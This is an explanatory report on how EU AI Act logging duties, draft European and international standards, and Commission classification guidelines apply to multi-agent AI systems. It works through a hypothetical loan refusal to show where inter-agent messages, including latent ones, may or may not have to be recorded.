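# Legal logging obligations as constraints on multi-agent AI architecture

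## Multi-agent AI systems, logs and the laws that require them

A logging obligation requires someone to keep records of what an automated system did, so that someone else can reconstruct its conduct later. The European Union's AI Act contains such an obligation for AI systems in sensitive uses, including lending and hiring. Bank supervisors publish guidance on the models that banks rely on, and regulators of particular industries have their own audit rules. Most of these texts were written for a single system that takes an input and produces an output. In many AI products, however, several AI programs now split a task and pass results back and forth before anything reaches a customer. If the record-keeping rules cover those exchanges and require firms to keep them readable, they also limit how a firm may design the system.

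### Agents and orchestrators

An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text, and the actions include querying a database, sending an email or writing to another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software by a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A fixed workflow instead follows steps that a programmer chose beforehand. Under the definition in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a system is not an agent merely because it contains a language model.

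The AI Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's help-desk answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the Act's general definition of an AI system already covers agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on the subject as "only preliminary".

A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs feed into one another. Often one agent is an orchestrator, which divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also describes distributed systems, in which agents hand work directly to their peers, and hybrids of the two arrangements.

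The choice of architecture affects record-keeping because an orchestrator is a convenient place to monitor the whole system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents. When agents interact directly as peers, it may be unclear who that operator is.

### One loan application

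Lending is a realistic setting for such a system. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes underwriting in which some agents extract data from an applicant's documents and compute preliminary scores, while others validate the results. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists creditworthiness assessment among the AI Act's high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest product duties.

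Suppose a lender runs four agents: an orchestrator, a document reader, a scoring agent and a policy checker. Someone applies to borrow €12,000 over four years, which they would repay at €280 a month. The agents exchange the following messages.

| Step | From and to | Channel | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator to document reader | Free text | An instruction to find the applicant's income, with three payslips and a bank statement |
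| 2 | Document reader to case file | Shared memory | Net monthly income: €2,060 |
| 3 | Document reader to orchestrator | Free text | A remark that the figure comes from the latest payslip, which is low because of unpaid leave; the two earlier payslips show €2,600 |
| 4 | Orchestrator to scoring agent | Free text | A request for a score, with a summary of the case that omits the remark |
| 5 | Credit bureau to scoring agent | Tool result | Existing repayments of €520 a month, none missed |
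| 6 | Scoring agent to policy checker | Structured message | A credit score, and total repayments of €800 a month with the new loan |
| 7 | Policy checker to orchestrator | Structured message | Fail: repayments come to 39% of the income in the case file, and the lender's limit is 35% |

The orchestrator then sends a refusal. On the applicant's usual pay, the repayments would have been 31% of income and the application would have passed. The document reader noted the unpaid leave at step 3, but the orchestrator left it out at step 4. No agent misread a document, and the policy checker applied its rule correctly, but the number it used needed a note about the leave.

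This is a common way for such systems to fail. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear or get summarised away after several handoffs through an orchestrator. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a submission to the US standards institute NIST, describes a similar failure, in which one agent extracts a wrong value and the next assumes it is valid. An investigator with only the payslips and the refusal could work out that the lender used the wrong income, but would need a record of steps 2 to 4 to find out which agent was responsible.

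### The channels between agents

A channel is any route by which one agent's output reaches another. The table lists most of the common kinds, which differ considerably in what a log can capture.

Free text is the most familiar way for agents to communicate. One agent writes a message in ordinary language and the other receives it as part of its input. Liu (2026) observes in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of the alternatives, that these messages also serve as an audit log and a debugging aid. At step 3, the lender gets a readable record as a by-product, because the document reader had to write its remark down to pass it on.

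The designer of a structured message fixes its fields in advance. Qi and colleagues give the example of MetaGPT, in which agents playing product managers, architects and engineers exchange requirement documents and design specifications. At a more technical level, protocols such as Google's A2A set a common format for communication between agents from different makers. Structured messages are easy to search and compare across thousands of cases, but they hold only what the designer foresaw. The lender's case file, for example, has a field for income but none for unpaid leave.

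Agents that share memory do not address messages to one another. They write to a common store, such as a database or a document, and others read from it when they need to. An investigator therefore has to know both what each agent wrote and which version another agent had read before it acted. Qi and colleagues describe implicit communication, in which agents infer one another's intentions from observed behaviour without any message.

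Tool results are a borderline case. When the scoring agent queries the credit bureau, the answer comes from outside the system, not from another agent. But if the scoring agent saves the bureau's file and the policy checker later retrieves it with a search tool, the tool has become a channel between the two agents. The same happens when a developer wraps an agent as a tool that other agents can call.

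A language model computes with long lists of numbers and converts them into text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. When agents exchange text, the sender has to do this conversion and the receiver has to turn the text back into numbers. Latent communication avoids both steps by sending the numbers directly. Liu reviews eighteen research works that take this approach. Some send embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Others send hidden states, the outputs of the model's successive layers. A third group sends the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to process the same text twice. With the cache, the receiver can continue as if it had read everything the sender read. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a further variant, in which developers leave both models unchanged and train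 a link between them that translates the sender's hidden states into artificial input for the receiver.

Latent communication is appealing because it is faster than text and can carry more information. Liu estimates that a single token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while one hidden state has a raw capacity above 40,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, since the receiver may not be able to use all of that raw capacity and a text message contains many tokens. Methods that pass hidden states also need access to the internals of both models, which a firm that rents its models through a vendor's interface normally lacks.

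Still, Liu reports that researchers have converged on a mixed design, in which agents give final answers in text but exchange latent representations with each other. A lender that adopted this design would send the applicant a readable letter. But if the document reader passed on its cache at step 3 instead of writing a remark, a person who opened the file would find only numbers, even though the unpaid leave would presumably be encoded in them.

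### What a log is and why law asks for one

NIST defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's systems and networks, and describes an *audit log* as chronological. This report concerns chronological logs that the system writes automatically as it runs. Four agents can easily produce four such logs. A trace is the ordered set of entries that belong to one task, such as one loan application, linked across all the agents that worked on it. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what the system did.

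According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), no single log in an agentic system captures the complete decision, because the decision is spread over several agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes existing audit models for assuming one application and one transaction. To build a trace from the logs of several agents, someone has to match records that come from different programs, are timestamped by different clocks and sometimes belong to different companies.

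Lawmakers want records for several purposes, which call for different kinds of records. To detect a fault, such as a jump in the lender's refusals in the week after a software update, a count of outcomes is enough, and nobody needs to read the messages. Investigating harm is more demanding, because the investigator needs to know what happened to one refused applicant. For this purpose, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions after the fact. Records also serve to prove compliance, which the European Commission's *Recital 71*, the passage on record-keeping in the AI Act's preamble, mentions alongside monitoring a system once it is on the market.

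*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that the applicant's right to an explanation under the Act has applied since August 2026, but the logging duty that could supply evidence for that explanation does not start until December 2027.

### Three families of rules, and how far they bind

The EU AI Act has the most general logging duty. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime.

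Model-risk guidance is supervisors' advice to banks on controlling the harm from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve issued the current American text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with two other agencies. It replaced guidance from 2011 and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

Sector audit rules specify which records a single industry must keep. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites vehicle software, where a United Nations cybersecurity regulation and a related industry standard already call for end-to-end traceability. It finds no equivalent yet for agents in power grids, robotics or communication networks.

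These texts differ in legal force. The articles of the AI Act are binding, and a provider (broadly, the firm that develops a system and markets it under its own name) must comply with those that apply to it. The recitals in the preamble explain the articles but impose no obligations themselves. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, which is a strong reason to follow it.

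The standard for logging is unfinished. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is a draft that went out for comment in May 2026. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, reports that a companion international draft would have logs include time stamps and component identifiers. If an agent counts as a component, such logs would come fairly close to recording which agent did what.

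Guidance has no legal force of its own. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from their guidance. But they can still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor control of models, so a prudent bank will probably not treat all of the guidance as optional.

### Three questions to ask of each rule

Whether any of these rules constrains the lender's four agents depends on three questions that are easy to run together.

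Article 12 refers to "events" and does not mention messages between agents. Nannini and colleagues think the Act deliberately leaves agents out of its categories, because the legislature chose to regulate AI systems and not architectural patterns. The American bank guidance mentions agentic AI only to exclude it. A general duty like Article 12's can still cover something it doesn't name, whereas the guidance's exclusion leaves the bank to decide on its own controls.

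Where the AI Act's text does not mention messages, its purposes may still require a record of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* interprets the Act as prescribing outcomes such as traceability and leaving the design to the provider. Whether a provider needs to record messages then depends on the purpose. Counting refusals doesn't require them, but investigating a single refusal probably does. Storing the payslips and running the agents again may not reproduce the original messages, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. On a second run, the orchestrator might well include the remark about unpaid leave. Mahale points out that measuring a step's effect means comparing it with what actually happened, so the records a provider keeps determine what anyone can establish later.

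The law's wording gives limited help on whether, or how easily, a person must be able to read a log's contents. Recital 71 calls for "comprehensible information" on how high-risk systems perform, but it refers to information in general rather than logs specifically, and recitals are not binding. A lender could save every key-value cache that its agents exchange, with timestamps, and have a complete record that none of its staff could understand. A supervisor who accepted that log would be enforcing a duty to record messages but not a duty to keep them legible.

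## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, headed "Record-keeping", has three paragraphs. Other articles determine who keeps the logs, for how long, and which authorities can see them. None of these articles mentions messages between agents, so whether the lender has to record what its four agents send each other depends on how broadly some very general wording is interpreted.

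### Article 12 clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of Article 12 is a design requirement that a system be able to log automatically throughout its life. A system whose records depend on an employee writing notes would fail it, and so would one that can log during testing but not in service. The paragraph covers only what the system is able to record, not what it does record about a given application. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), a compliance checklist developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes Article 12 as a duty to establish and maintain an ongoing record-keeping system. That is a fair description of Article 12 combined with the Act's separate duties to keep logs, but it is broader than paragraph 1.

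Paragraph 2 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The EU AI Act defines the intended purpose by how the provider describes the system in the instructions for use, the advertising and the technical documentation, so the provider has considerable influence over the standard its logs must meet. A lender whose agents only sort applications before a loan officer decides can argue for a less detailed log than a lender whose agents issue refusals on their own. But a vendor whose advertising promised banks a reason for every refusal would struggle to defend a log that doesn't allow those reasons to be reconstructed.

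The logs must cover events that are relevant for any of these purposes:

- **Risk and modification (point a).** The events help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification". That term means a change that the provider did not plan for when it first checked the system against the Act, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.
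- **Post-market monitoring (point b).** The events help the provider to track how the system performs once customers are using it.
- **Monitoring by the deployer (point c).** The events help the firm that uses the system to watch it in operation.

Mahale argues that these purposes limit how much logging the Act requires, because all of them concern the system as a whole. A provider could log enough to notice that its system presents a risk and to measure performance over the years, and still be unable to establish which retrieval, tool call or model step determined the outcome of a contested case.

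Paragraph 3 contains the Act's only list of minimum log contents. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Credit scoring and hiring appear under other points of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so, as Mahale points out, the Act sets no minimum log content for them. Even if the biometric list did apply, it would not help much with the lender's refusal, because it covers what goes into a system, what comes out and who checked the result, but none of the steps in between.

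### A general description and a record of one occasion

The Act's rules on technical documentation come closest to addressing the inner structure of a multi-agent system. Annex IV, point 2(c), requires the provider to explain "how software components build on or feed into each other". For the lender, this would probably be a diagram of the four agents and the case file, with arrows showing the routes between them. An expert studying it might well notice that the scoring agent receives only a summary written by the orchestrator, and might worry about what such summaries leave out.

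But the diagram would be the same for every applicant, so it could not show that the orchestrator omitted the remark about unpaid leave from one summary. Mahale concludes that neither provision requires a record of how the components interacted on a single occasion, because Annex IV requires a general description before the system goes on the market, and Article 12 lets the provider choose how much detail to log about events. Many providers will log more than the Act requires to help with their own debugging.

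Article 18(1) requires providers to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. If the lender refuses the application on 10 January 2028, it could delete the log on 10 July and still meet the six-month minimum. An authority that took up a complaint in September would still get the diagram but might find no record of the refusal. Mahale would like firms to keep both for the same period, but acknowledges that keeping logs for ten years raises a question under data protection law, which restricts how long firms may store personal data, such as payslips in a log.

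### Who keeps the logs and who can see them

Article 19(1) puts the six-month duty on providers and Article 26(6) puts it on deployers. Both limit it to logs "under their control". A lender that built its own agents is both provider and deployer and controls most of what they produce. If it rents its language model from a vendor, however, it controls the text it sends and receives but probably not the records on the vendor's servers. The credit bureau also has its own logs. Mahale observes that when a system relies on several outside services, nobody needs to hold the whole trace.

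For banks, Article 19(2) makes the logs part of the records that financial-services law already requires, so a bank doesn't have to keep two archives. But the provision does little to settle what the logs should contain. Mahale notes that the level of detail in those records was never meant for working out which component of an AI system caused an outcome.

Article 21(2) lets a competent authority obtain the logs from a provider if the authority gives reasons for its request. Mahale describes this as access to a record "whose granularity the provider sets". Other provisions give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, access to the technical documentation and training data, and to source code as a last resort.

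If a log records too little to serve the purposes in Article 12(2), the system breaches Article 12, and the authority can object to the log itself. But the authority would have to establish which events were relevant, whereas for a biometric system it could cite the list in paragraph 3.

### An Act without agents

Mahale searched the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems and did not find the words "agent", "agentic", "multi-agent", "orchestration" or "reasoning". "Traceability" appears once, in Article 12(2), and is not defined. "Step" refers only to developing a system, not running it.

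The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added an Annex XIV with codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". Bodies use these codes to state which systems they are competent to assess, so the new entry has no effect on logging. It shows that legislators had agents in mind in 2026, but they left Article 12's wording on events unchanged. They may have thought that wording broad enough, or they may not have considered the matter.

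The Act leaves the technical detail of logging to a harmonised standard, as EU product law usually does, but the Commission's request for that standard refers back to the Act. Mahale examined the request, which the Commission made to the European standards bodies in its decision C(2025) 3871 of June 2025. The passage on logging is two sentences long and calls for specifications on record-keeping that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12".

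Mahale calls this delegation circular, which is accurate if we look only at the official texts. But the request uses the same wording for other subjects, and it is normal to ask engineers to work out the details of a legal requirement. The circularity has practical consequences only if the engineers add nothing, so the draft standards matter more than the request.

### The two draft standards

The European draft standard for logging is CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, and Europe also plans to adopt its international companion, ISO/IEC 24970. According to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international text supplies the technical specification, while the European text fits it to the Act and can give firms a presumption of compliance. The European draft incorporates at least part of the international text into its own requirements, so a firm that wants the presumption will probably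 have to follow both.

| | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Public enquiry, which ended on 20 August 2026 | Final draft, reached by June 2026 |
| Planned European publication | 30 May 2027 | 14 June 2027 |
| How it treats events | Any change of state, with the provider choosing the level of traceability | Events selected according to risk |
| Exchanges between AI systems or components | Not among its examples of events | Possible sources of log data |

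The German standards institute DIN also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Mahale found no standard under the Act that the EU had cited in its Official Journal, so it seems no firm can rely on the presumption of conformity yet.

Anyone can buy the CEN-CENELEC draft of prEN 18229-1 from DIN, at prices from €90.50, and its definitions already settle many questions. Mahale is too strict in also treating its contents as unknown, reasoning that drafts at the enquiry stage are not public.

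The most important of them concerns traceability, which CEN-CENELEC define in the context of Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is much narrower than being able to reconstruct a decision. If a log proved that the lender's agents were all the approved versions on the day of the refusal, and were doing the job the lender built them for, it would arguably provide traceability in the draft's sense, even if it didn't record the unpaid leave. The definition does require an account of "how the system was functioning", which leaves some room to argue for a broader reading. But if it survives into the final standard, it will support Mahale's view that the duty stops at the level of the system.

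The draft defines events much more broadly, as changes of state "of any type". Its examples include changes in sensor readings, inputs from connected systems, accuracy, security status and data quality, but not messages between agents. The clause on which events to log follows the purposes in Article 12(2). Its headings cover hazardous situations, substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by deployers, and none concerns communication inside a system.

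One provision could require providers to keep logs for considerably longer. A provider must examine the hazards it has identified and, if any could cause irreversible harm, keep logs until that harm can be identified and attributed. A mistaken loan refusal may be reversible, since the lender can reconsider, but the harm might be irreversible if the applicant lost a house because the loan did not arrive.

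The international draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (the 2025 version circulated for comment in Europe), comes closer to describing agents. It lists interacting AI systems among the possible sources of log data, with "decision handoffs" and "multi-model coordination" as examples. It also mentions communication between an AI system and its components. The document reader's remark at step 3 and the orchestrator's summary at step 4 would each fit one of these descriptions.

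However, both passages use "can", which in a standard marks a possibility rather than a requirement, for which the word is "shall". The requirements in the CEN text are more conditional. Firms must log relevant events that the system's components cause or observe, but they decide which events are relevant according to risk. Logging must allow someone to connect related events where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. The draft also uses "can" for human readability, although it recommends recording entries so that they remain interpretable over time.

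The strictest requirement for the lender may be the CEN draft's rule that technical documentation must explain and justify the firm's criteria for choosing which events to log. If the lender did not log the handoffs between its agents, it would have to explain why in writing, and an authority could later compare those reasons with what went wrong. The final draft may differ from the 2025 text on any of these points.

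### When the duties start

None of these logging duties applies yet. The AI Act's original timetable would have started them for lending and hiring on 2 August 2026. According to the Official Journal, the European Union postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, with the sole exception of Article 6(5). Section 2 contains Article 12 and the documentation duty, and Section 3 contains the duties to keep logs and to hand them over. The capability, the archive and the authorities' access therefore all start together:

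- on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring;
- on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, which Annex I lists.

The amending regulation gives late standards as one reason for the delay. Even with the delay, providers of credit-scoring systems will have only about six months to build to prEN 18229-1 if it appears on 30 May 2027 as planned. According to the register that Mahale consulted, the Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, before either standard is due.

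The European Union has widened the guidelines that the Commission must issue, which now cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, including Article 12 and the deployer's duties. The Commission must also produce a template for post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Article 12(2) ties logging to that monitoring, so a template that required data on individual components would in effect widen the logging duty.

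The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the starting date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that launches its four agents in November 2027 and leaves their design unchanged would have no duty under Article 12. If it later replaced the text messages between them with latent communication, that would plausibly count as a significant change, and Article 12 would apply from then on. The exemption therefore gives the lender a reason to keep its existing architecture, regardless of what the logging rules require.

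### The loan application under Article 12

If the duties already applied to the lender, a literal reading of Article 12 would treat the possible log entries for the refused application roughly as follows.

| Possible entry | Does Article 12 require it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The application, the refusal and their dates | Yes, in substance | Nobody can monitor the system without a record of outcomes |
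| Changes to the agents' models or instructions | Yes, in substance | They may amount to a substantial modification |
| Income, score and failed check (steps 2, 6 and 7) | Probably | They show whether the system works as intended |
| Payslips and the credit bureau's answer (steps 1 and 5) | Unclear | The Act expressly requires input data only for biometric matches |
| The remark about unpaid leave and the summary without it (steps 3 and 4) | Only if they are relevant to a risk | No provision mentions exchanges between agents |

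Even the first two rows are inferences, because paragraph 2 lists purposes and leaves the provider to work out the log entries. These inferences are safe, because a lender could not seriously argue that it could monitor the system if it could not tell an authority how many people its agents had refused or when it had last replaced a model.

The document reader's remark was supposed to reach the scoring agent through the orchestrator. Sending it was an event, both in the ordinary sense and under CEN-CENELEC's draft definition, because it changed the information the orchestrator had. The draft also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, which could cover the orchestrator's failure to pass the remark on. But a program can log an omission only if someone has specified what should happen, and the lender's case file had no field for unpaid leave.

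The dispute would therefore be about relevance. The best argument for logging the exchange starts from point (a) of paragraph 2. People take unpaid leave to look after children or sick relatives, and a system that repeatedly mistakes their reduced pay for their usual income might violate their fundamental right to non-discrimination. If the provider knows that an orchestrator tends to drop details from its summaries, the handoffs are where this risk arises, so events in them are relevant to identifying it. On this argument, the ceiling that Mahale describes is not fixed, because a risk to the system's users can originate in a single channel, and the provider may trace it to that channel through its own risk analysis.

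The lender could reasonably reply that point (a) concerns *identifying* risky situations, and that it could identify this one without reading any messages. It could compare the incomes in its case files with the payslips and look for applicants whose latest payslip was unusually low. Here the figures were €2,060 and €2,600, so a simple check would catch the difference. The check would not identify the agent responsible, but Article 12 does not clearly require that.

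The reply holds only if the lender kept the payslips, or at least the figures from them. A provider that logs neither its inputs nor the messages between its agents could not make the comparison, and would struggle to explain how it expected to notice the risk. Article 12 seems to let the provider choose between recording the exchanges and recording enough at either end to detect when something has gone wrong in between.

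Even if the exchange is relevant, a log entry could record that it happened without recording its contents. For example, an entry could state that the document reader sent the orchestrator a 40-word message at 10:42, but omit the text. The CEN draft says what data an entry "can" include. An entry without the text would be nearly useless for detecting lost details, so the lender would need to log the text if it relied on its message log to identify that risk. Article 12 would not prevent the lender from relying on something else.

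The same reasoning applies when the exchange is not in words. Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment software in which one stage extracts information from CVs, another turns it into vectors, and a third scores candidates by comparing those vectors with the job description. The stages already exchange numbers that no recruiter could read. Because hiring is a high-risk use, providers of such software will have to comply with Article 12. The article requires them to record the events relevant to its three purposes, whether the stages exchange vectors or sentences, and contains no rule against using vectors.

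## Whether communicating agents count as one system or several

Article 12 applies to a "high-risk AI system", so applying it to the lender's agents first requires deciding how many systems there are. At step 4, the orchestrator requests a score by sending the scoring agent a summary that leaves out the remark about unpaid leave. If the four agents are one system, its input is the application with its payslips, its output is the refusal, and the summary is internal processing. If the scoring agent is a separate system, the summary is an output of one system and an input to another.

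The rules more easily cover a summary passed between agents if the agents count as separate systems. In the draft European logging standard, the closest example of an event is input from connected systems. Article 72(2) of the EU AI Act, on monitoring a product after its release, requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems. Neither text clearly covers a message that stays inside one system. But treating agents as separate systems could also remove the logging duty for some of them, because an agent that counts as its own system may not be high-risk.

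### What the definition leaves open

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents satisfy every element of this definition. The wording on autonomy covers both an agent that asks for approval at every step and one that never asks, and the wording on adaptiveness covers an agent that accumulates memories.

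The definition can fit both a single agent and a group of agents. The scoring agent infers a score from a summary, and the four agents together infer a refusal from a set of payslips. The definition doesn't specify which to count as the system. A policy checker that only compared two percentages would probably not meet the definition alone, since it infers nothing, but it could still be a component of a system that does.

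Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model involves two regulated objects. Chapter V of the Act governs the model and sets duties for its maker, while Chapter III governs the agent if it is high-risk.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, would count several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The aim is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting up a product. The draft extends this principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Horion, a lawyer who discussed the draft with the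 law firm Pinsent Masons, called this "a particularly helpful signal" now that agentic systems are becoming common.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, and the Act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The document reader does this when it copies an income from a payslip into a case file. Under the draft it would still lose the exemption, because the figure is used in the check that decides the application. An agent that only booked appointments at the lender's branch would probably stay outside the high-risk system, since the draft leaves out components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers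 expect.

The draft is not entirely consistent. A later paragraph denies the exemption to systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Read literally, that paragraph would deny the exemption to any system that belongs to a multi-agent system. It also refers back to a paragraph on a different subject. Given the draft's stated aim, the narrower version, which includes the high-risk condition, is probably the intended one.

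Final guidelines do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, and *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, met on 16 November and discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its future work. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

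The European Commission also limits the draft to classification and plans separate guidelines on the resulting requirements. The draft therefore does not establish that Article 12 applies to the combination as a whole. Still, it would be odd to count four agents as one system when deciding whether the logging duty applies but not when deciding what to log. A provider that follows the draft should expect to be responsible for the logs of the whole combination, including parts that would have been exempt on their own.

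If a lender builds all four agents, it is fairly clear that they are one system, that the lender is its provider, and that every message between them is internal. The lender's own programs send and receive all the messages, so it can hold nearly the whole trace. Latent communication is most practical when one firm chooses all the models, so the exchanges most likely to be unreadable are the ones the Act would treat as internal.

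### A scoring agent from a vendor

Suppose the lender buys the scoring agent from a vendor, which runs it on its own servers. The agents still serve one purpose together, so under the draft guidelines they would probably remain one system for classification. But if the vendor markets the scoring agent for scoring consumers, that agent is also a high-risk system in its own right, and the vendor is its provider.

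Article 25 determines who has the provider's duties when several firms are involved. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an official online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, gives three ways in which another firm becomes the provider. It can put its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, substantially modify such a system, or change the purpose of some other system so that it becomes high-risk. The lender might do any of these, for instance by selling the vendor's scoring under its own brand or by using a general document-analysis agent to judge creditworthiness.

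The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The listed items do not include logs of individual customers' cases.

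The Act requires firms to keep only the logs under their control. If each firm records what its own programs send and receive, and the vendor's product consists of two agents, the records of one application are divided among the firms.

| Record | Lender | Vendor | Credit bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, income and remark (steps 1 to 3) | Yes | No | No |
| Summary sent for scoring (step 4) | As sent | As received | No |
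| Credit bureau's answer (step 5) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Messages between the vendor's two agents | No | Yes | No |
| Score and total repayments (step 6) | As received | As sent | No |
| Failed check (step 7) | Yes | No | No |

In the original example, the lender could still find the fault, because its own orchestrator dropped the remark before anything reached the vendor. If the orchestrator had instead passed the remark on, and the vendor's first agent had left it out of its message to the second, the lender would see the remark go out and a score come back that did not reflect it. The record showing where the remark was lost would be on the vendor's servers.

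If the vendor is still a provider, it has to keep that record, assuming Article 12 required its system to make one. If Article 25 has moved the role to the lender, the lender has the provider's duty, but the vendor, which is no longer the provider of that system, controls the logs. On a literal reading, neither firm would then have a statutory duty to keep the messages between the vendor's two agents.

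A contract can close this gap. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The lender could insist that this include access to the vendor's logs. The vendor could reply that the lender doesn't need those logs to comply, because Article 12 does not require a record of every step inside a scoring agent. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, which would be a sensible place to settle whether vendors should share these logs.

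Many products involve more than two firms. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that AI value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. If a vendor's scoring agent consulted a third company's agent, the table would need another column, and the lender might not know about the third company's agent.

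### An agent acting for the applicant

The applicant may also have an agent, such as a personal assistant that fills in the form and answers the lender's questions. This agent is better viewed as a separate system. Its provider did not design it to assess creditworthiness, and the lender neither chose nor configured it. The rule in the draft guidelines concerns AI systems that form part of a more complex one, whereas this agent works for the applicant. One phrase in the draft could still be stretched to include it, because its answers and the outputs of the lender's agents may jointly influence the decision.

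Suppose the lender's orchestrator asks why the latest payslip is lower than the others, and the assistant wrongly replies that the applicant has moved to shorter hours. The lender can log this reply as an input but can't tell whether the assistant misread a document, misunderstood the applicant or made the answer up. The assistant is probably not high-risk, in which case Article 12 does not require its provider to log anything.

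Article 72(2) applies most naturally here, because the assistant is plainly another AI system. The lender might find, for example, that applications from one brand of assistant fail unusually often. Since the Act ties logging to this kind of monitoring, the lender would have good reason to log which assistant it dealt with and what that assistant wrote, though it would still have only its own records of the exchange.

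Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, calls this problem fragmented visibility. Each provider analyses the interactions its own system encounters, and the Act has no mechanism for providers to share what they find. The assistant's maker might have noticed the same misreadings in its dealings with twenty other lenders, but those lenders would not hear about it.

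### Agents on a person's own hardware

A person who runs several agents on their own computer to compare loan offers for themselves is not a deployer under the Act, because a deployer acts in a professional capacity. They therefore have none of a deployer's duties. Even if every message is stored on one disk, they are free to delete it.

The hardware makes no difference. A shopkeeper who used the same computer and agents to rank job applicants would be acting professionally, and hiring is a high-risk use. By giving general-purpose agents this purpose, the shopkeeper would probably become the provider under Article 25 as well as the deployer, and would have to both make sure the system could log events and keep the logs.

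The shopkeeper might get little help with this. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. The author of a free orchestration program would therefore have no duty to agree on technical assistance. But the shopkeeper would hold the whole trace unless one of the agents called an outside service.

### Proposals for connecting the records

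Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, argues that incident reports will be as fragmented as the logs. Makers of general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each describes only what its own logs show, so no authority would receive a full account of how the systems interacted. Users and researchers who notice a pattern from outside have no formal way to report it.

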